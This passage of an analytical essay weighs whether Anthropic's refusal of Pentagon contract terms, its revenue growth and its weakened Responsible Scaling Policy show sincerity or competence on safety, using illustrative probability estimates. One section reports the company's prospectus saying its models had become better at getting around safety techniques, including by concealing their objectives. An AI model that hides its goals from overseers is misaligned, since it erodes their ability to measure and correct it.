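Anthropic's business grew rapidly in the months after the refusal. Its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The $150 million a year that Ramasamy expected to lose was under 2% of the earlier figure and about 0.3% of the later one. Investors more than doubled their valuation of the company, to $965 billion.

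Futurum attributes the growth mainly to business customers and to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it would be a mistake to credit the refusal. Futurum also warns that Anthropic's accounting makes its revenue look larger than that of rivals that report on a different basis. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the blacklisting. The figures show that the company could easily afford what it lost, but they don't show that it profited from refusing.

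The best evidence of a gain is in consumer use. In early March the Center for AI Safety reported that more than a million new users a day had recently been joining Anthropic. It did not say why, but weeks of headlines about Anthropic standing up to the Pentagon probably helped, as did a difficult week for OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged that the announcement of its own Pentagon deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security*.

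New users are worth less to Anthropic than to a company that depends on consumer subscriptions. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business products, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, and business customers were the ones who expressed fear and doubt.

Refusing the terms may also have helped Anthropic keep staff. Kahn reported before the deadline that outside commentators expected some employees to resign if the company gave in. Many employees had joined because of its safety mission, and losing leading researchers could easily have hurt the company more than losing a $200 million contract.

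### Do the gains spoil the signal?

A refusal is weaker evidence of sincerity if its benefits would also give an insincere developer a reason to refuse. Suppose the prospect of good publicity and the fear of resignations raise the share of insincere developers that would refuse from 20% to 50%. The observer's estimate of the probability that a developer that refuses is sincere is then 80 / (80 + 50), or about 62%, instead of 80%.

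But only gains that Anthropic could foresee matter here, because an unexpected gain does not change what the decision revealed about the person who made it. By 26 February the Secretary of Defense had told Amodei exactly what he would lose, while most of the benefits were guesswork. Anthropic could not have counted on OpenAI embarrassing itself the following night. It could have predicted some goodwill and the reaction of its staff, since people in the industry remembered the revolt at Google over Project Maven. On these made-up numbers, a fair estimate is probably between 62% and 80%.

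The threat of resignations could make an insincere boss behave exactly like a sincere one. If Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms only to keep his researchers, outsiders learn little about his values from the refusal but a good deal about theirs. That may be nearly as reassuring about Anthropic's future behavior as a sincere refusal, as long as those researchers stay and keep caring how its models are used.

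Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested an unusual reason for Anthropic to hold firm. Future versions of Claude will learn about their character partly from news stories about Claude, so giving in might set them a bad example. An insincere developer would hardly worry about that, so if Toner was right about Anthropic's thinking, this is the kind of motive that makes sincere and insincere developers act differently.

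The next developer that refuses will send a weaker signal in one respect, because it will know that Anthropic defied the Pentagon and was worth $965 billion within a few months. But it will also know that an appeals court has upheld the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier over its contract terms. While a large company with many other customers might accept that risk, a start-up that depends on defence work would have much more to lose, so observers should give it more credit for refusing.

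### Money, promises and competence

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms is good evidence that it is willing to lose money for its principles, mixed evidence about whether it keeps its promises, and almost no evidence about whether it is good at making models safe. Willingness to lose money doesn't guarantee that a developer will keep its promises, and neither guarantees that it can make its models safe.

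David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, had accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning that it exaggerates the dangers of AI to get rules that only a few rich companies can follow. The refusal counts against this theory. A company with that plan needs allies in government, so antagonising the president and the defence secretary at once would make little sense unless it was betting on the next administration.

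Anthropic kept two of its promised limits under heavy pressure, but it had already agreed to give up most of the others. Critics also think those two were too narrow to prove much.

Refusing a contract can show that a developer is careful, but it doesn't show that the developer is able to make its models safe. Amodei argued against autonomous weapons on the grounds that today's models are not reliable enough for them. He deserves credit for saying so about his own product, but he was also admitting that Anthropic does not know how to make Claude reliable enough.

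### The commitment that Anthropic dropped

In the same week as Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic weakened its most important safety promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle the dangers of more powerful models. According to Kahn, the policy had committed Anthropic never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety controls. The new version commits it to matching or surpassing its competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic also says it will delay a model if it believes it has a clear lead over its rivals and the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

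The old promise required Anthropic to stop when its safeguards were inadequate, whatever anyone else was doing. The new one lowers the standard Anthropic has to meet if other developers' safety efforts are poor, and it requires a delay only when Anthropic is clearly ahead and so has the least to lose by waiting.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Time magazine that "unilateral commitments" no longer made sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". As the Center for AI Safety describes the company's reasoning, Anthropic would fall behind if it alone kept to stricter rules, and would do little to reduce the overall risk. The Center criticized the change as the latest in a series of weakened commitments at Anthropic and other developers. It warned of a vicious cycle in which each company's looser rules speed up the race and push the others to loosen theirs. It added that OpenAI and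 Google DeepMind also lacked a robust commitment against releasing highly dangerous models.

Kaplan's argument that it makes no sense to hold back from training when others won't is hard to reconcile with Amodei's refusal of the Pentagon's terms that week. Google and xAI were willing to accept those terms, so Anthropic's two exceptions were also unilateral commitments that did little to reduce the overall risk. Kaplan's argument seems to apply equally to holding back from selling.

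Anthropic has a decent answer. A developer that stops training ceases to be competitive within months and loses its influence over how the technology develops, whereas one that loses a military customer can carry on, as Anthropic did. Failing to prevent a harm is also morally different from supplying the tool for it, and Amodei had said he would not "knowingly" supply a dangerous product.

But the first part of that answer implies that Anthropic keeps the promises it can afford. That is probably more accurate than the headlines from February, though less inspiring. It also gives people less reason to rely on Anthropic's promises about catastrophic risks, because those will be the most expensive to keep. A model that could help someone start a pandemic might also be the most useful model Anthropic has built, and withholding it could cost the company far more than losing the Pentagon's business.

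An observer can add the policy change to the earlier calculation. If 40% of sincere developers and 80% of insincere ones would have dropped the old commitment under the same competitive pressure, the estimate falls from 80% after the refusal to (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8), or about 67%, which is still higher than the original 50%. Someone who thinks sincere developers would almost never drop such a commitment should end up with a much lower estimate.

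Kahn mentions another compromise, a $1.5 billion settlement in 2025 with copyright holders whose books Anthropic had taken from pirate libraries to train Claude. The settlement is poor evidence about safety, because almost any company would settle a lawsuit that it might have lost at ruinous expense. Kahn also gives examples of Anthropic declining to compromise, such as its decisions not to put advertising in Claude and not to build romantic chatbots. Those decisions may cost it some revenue, but nobody was threatening to destroy the company over them.

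### Can outsiders check the safety work itself?

Evidence about competence has to come from people who examine the models and the company's methods. Anthropic's own prospectus contains some of the most candid evidence. According to Nolan, the company told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It added that its ability to measure their alignment, or how closely they pursue the aims it intended, "may decline as a result".

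Anthropic also warned that misuse of AI in biology could do even more harm than the cyberattacks already under way. Investors can sue a company for misleading them, so these statements deserve more weight than a blog post, although fear of lawsuits also encourages a company to sound gloomy.

Readers can learn more about safety from the admission about measurement than from anything in the Pentagon dispute. A company can be sincere and lose a lot of money for its principles, yet still be unable to tell whether its models are safe.

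An outside evaluator with access to the models and to unpublished test results could check the company's judgement. A developer that allowed this, and let the evaluator publish its criticisms, would be giving some evidence of its sincerity, because an insincere developer would be less willing to risk the embarrassment. The findings would also be useful to people who don't care about the developer's motives.

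The five cases in Anthropic's September report on misuse are better evidence than the prospectus of whether Claude would help a scientist build a biological weapon. The company published them itself, including the one in which its filters let a complete grant application through. Publishing that case is an encouraging sign of the company's honesty, but the case raises some doubt about its filters.

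### Did anyone trust Anthropic more?

A good test would be to ask the same people, before and after February, whether they believed what Anthropic and its rivals said about safety. The YouGov/Economist poll that Wiblin cited instead measured opinion on company limits on military use. People can approve of such limits without believing anything else a company tells them, for example because they distrust the Pentagon.

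Customers' behaviour is no clearer. The million people a day who signed up may have done so because they trusted Anthropic, disliked Trump or had heard that Claude was good at writing code. The businesses that hesitated were mostly worried about the government's reaction, not Claude's safety.

Among experts, the OpenAI and Google employees who backed Anthropic in court came closest to expressing confidence in the company. But they supported its view of autonomous weapons and its right to express that view, and did not vouch for its safety work in general.

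The refusal reduced the military's trust in Anthropic, which Anthropic needed if it wanted to keep working with the military. A supplier that won't drop its limits looks principled to a civilian who fears surveillance, but Michael saw one that might fail him in the middle of an operation. Both were reacting to the same evidence that Anthropic would put its own judgement ahead of its customer's wishes, and Michael had no more reason than the civilian to doubt that Anthropic meant it.
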